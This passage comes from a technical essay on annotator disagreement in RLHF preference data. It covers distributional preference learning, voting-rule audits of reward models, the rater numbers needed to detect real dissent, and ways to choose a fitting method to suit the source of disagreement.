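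*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the first two rows. To find the causes of disagreement, three of the researchers read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and marked every reason that seemed to apply. Length was the most common, marked in 38 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Format was marked in 20 and 32 per cent, and ambiguous prompts in 20 and 22 per cent. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or judge differently, were marked in 14 and 24 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the reasons from the texts without asking the annotators, so they could not distinguish a preference about length from a careless click on two responses of different lengths.

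The other two rows, from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, show that instability is common too. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges, the researchers attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't describe labels in general.

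Removing inconsistent annotators can also shift the result in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Filtering out the less consistent half reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A developer who discards these labels as noise therefore also makes the harm standard stricter. Whether that improves a reward model is untested.

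Aggregate results can hide such differences. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts label each pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that the two groups disagree substantially on individual pairs but rank the six language models identically. The rankings agree in large part because there are so few models, since the same disturbance would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86.

Reward models' scores mostly fail to reflect the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models with 8 billion parameters and found that the gap between two responses' scores was about as large on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even when training used every label instead of the majority's. They then tested whether small gaps could identify contested pairs. The models' AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Part of the problem is that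 each response gets a single score, so a gap of zero can mean either that two responses are equally good or that people are evenly and strongly divided.

### Distributional preference learning as a detector

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning (DPL) in 2023 to detect hidden context. Their model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In the mean-and-variance version, the distribution is normal with mean μ_a and standard deviation s_a, and a vote for a over b has the loss

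−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. To summarise a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

r² = variance of the means/(variance of the means + average of the variances s_a²).

A value near 1 means that the response explains most of the variation in scores, while a low value suggests hidden context. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the mean-and-variance model gave 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined. The second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture of objectives without labels for which objective applied.

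When the loss is applied to the ten annotators with a free mean and variance for each response, the fit approaches an exact match to all three vote shares as the standard deviations of b and c become negligible compared with a's. Response a then has the highest mean, about a quarter of its own standard deviation above b and c, and r² is only 0.04. The fit correctly identifies a as the divisive response, which six people rank first and four rank last. But the fit would be the same if everyone preferred a and found it hard to judge. Hidden context includes random slips, so a low r² is a reason to investigate dissent but doesn't identify its source.

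A developer can also use the distribution to penalise divisive responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this by ranking responses by the first percentile of their scores instead of the mean. With the second version of DPL, this reduced the rate of preferring harmful responses to jailbreak prompts from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 per cent. Among the ten annotators, the same rule would move *a* from first place to last. The rule is more appropriate when dissent may point to a safety failure than when it reflects a difference of taste.

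Later work has improved the detector. Zhang and colleagues tested the original mean-and-variance loss on contested pairs and obtained an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. Their version, which is also trained on ties and on whether a preference was slight or strong, reached 0.615 and 0.582. A model that predicts the whole distribution of ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These results improve on a single score but are still too weak to classify individual pairs reliably.

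*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses a different weakness, which is that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. Multiplying them all by the same number changes neither the predicted votes nor the ratio r². The paper therefore adds two coarse labels per response, for whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. If 84 per cent of judgements put a response above the low threshold and 16 per cent above the high one, its mean lies halfway between the thresholds and its standard deviation is half the distance between them. In the experiments these labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so they don't directly show how much people differ.

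*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates error from disagreement by definition. It treats differences over how good each response is as legitimate, but it counts ratings that contradict the recorded preference as errors and filters them out. If the recorded preference is a over b, this filter would apparently remove all four dissenters.

### Auditing a trained reward model

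The voting rule derived from a loss is only a prediction about a real reward model, and a developer can test that prediction with a small set of new votes.

1. Choose prompts with three to five responses each. Have the same annotators judge every pair, with a "no preference" option, and repeat some of the questions later.
2. Compute the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rankings from half of the annotators. Keep the sets on which the rules disagree, and confirm the disagreement with the other half. Without that second step, the selection would favour sampling accidents.
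3. Score the responses with the reward model. On the pairs that the rules order differently, count how often the model agrees with each rule.
4. Do the same for sets on which all the rules agree. Frequent failures there point to a problem other than the voting rule.
5. Retrain the model on the same data at several robustness settings, with several random seeds each, and see whether the order changes where the derivation predicts.

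Three responses are enough to distinguish Borda from Copeland and Kemeny. If no majority is tied, Copeland and Kemeny can choose different sole winners only when there are at least five responses. Four responses form six pairs, so a sole Copeland winner must beat all three of the others, and Kemeny then ranks it first too.

With the ten annotators' shares and free scores, the model in step 5 should switch from b to a as γ rises under gamma divergence, but should not switch at any setting under density power divergence. That pattern would be much stronger evidence about the voting rule than a single ranking.

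### False alarms

The most common problem is likely to be too few raters. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of a share estimated from m independent labels as p(1 − p)/m. With ten raters, a share of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.15, so it is easily compatible with an even split. About 96 raters would put it two standard errors above one half. The Borda result is harder to establish in this example. The points that one annotator gives b minus those they give a have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1.89, so it would take about 750 annotators to establish b's lead with the same confidence. An audit should therefore use sets with larger differences, or pool the results of many sets.

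The audit's raters may also differ from those who labelled the training data, just as crowdworkers and experts differed in MultiPref. The model could then fail the test even if it followed the training annotators' Borda ranking perfectly.

Uneven sampling can make a standard fit look majoritarian. With the ten annotators, for example, the fit ranks *a* first if *c* comes up rarely enough in training. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, in which raising the third response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two responses. It also reports that in a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car, a moderate change in the sampling of answers changed the Borda winner. The remedy is to compute the audit's Borda ranking with each opponent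 weighted as it is in the training data.

Limited flexibility can have the same effect. A model with a single feature, for example, can't put b first if b lies between a and c on that feature. To check for this, a developer can fit the same loss to the audit votes with a free score for each response. If the free fit puts b first and the reward model doesn't, the loss isn't the cause. A strong penalty or a short training run can also lead to the reverse mistake by making a sigmoid loss look like Borda.

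### Matching the fit to the source of dissent

| Finding | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| Errors are about equally common on every pair | Standard fit to all the labels |
| Errors are concentrated on pairs that are hard to judge | A fit that follows majorities, with many raters per pair |
| Many annotators have no preference | A "no preference" option, counted as half a vote each way |
| Annotators apply different criteria | Clearer instructions, or one fit per criterion |
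| Annotators have stable, different preferences | Separate reward models, or one model with an openly chosen voting rule |

Equal error rates leave the Borda order intact, so they are no reason to change the rule. Unequal rates are the best argument for robust fitting. Suppose all ten annotators really prefer a to b and b to c, but err 40 per cent of the time on pairs that involve a and 10 per cent of the time when comparing b with c. Every majority is correct, so Copeland and Kemeny recover the true ranking, while the standard fit puts b first. A mild robust setting may still put b first.

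Counting "no preference" as half a vote each way gives the same shares, on average, as forcing people to guess. Dropping those answers changes the shares much more. In the population where 80 per cent have no preference, it would turn a 60–40 split into unanimity for a.

When preferences are stable, discarding the minority's votes removes accurate information about what people want. If one model must serve everyone, the choice between Borda and a majority rule is a value judgement, and which does more good depends on how much each person has at stake. A developer can avoid part of that choice by modelling people separately. Freedman's system represents each annotator's reward model as a weighted sum of a few shared components. According to work that Freedman cites, ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights. The system then combines the individual models' votes under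 a stated rule, which anyone can inspect or replace.

Halpern and colleagues describe another approach, which fits a small collection of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed shares. For the ten annotators, three models weighted 60, 30 and 10 per cent would reproduce them. But other sets of rankings fit the same shares, so a developer needs labels linked to individual annotators to identify the groups.

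Those labels don't make it easy to train a single model with methods like DPO, however. Shirali and colleagues show that, even when every type of user labels every pair, the only losses that reliably lead to the policy with the highest average reward are those that use only the pairs on which all types agree. The ten annotators' three rankings don't all agree on any pair, so such a loss could use none of their 30 votes, whereas separate reward models could use them all.
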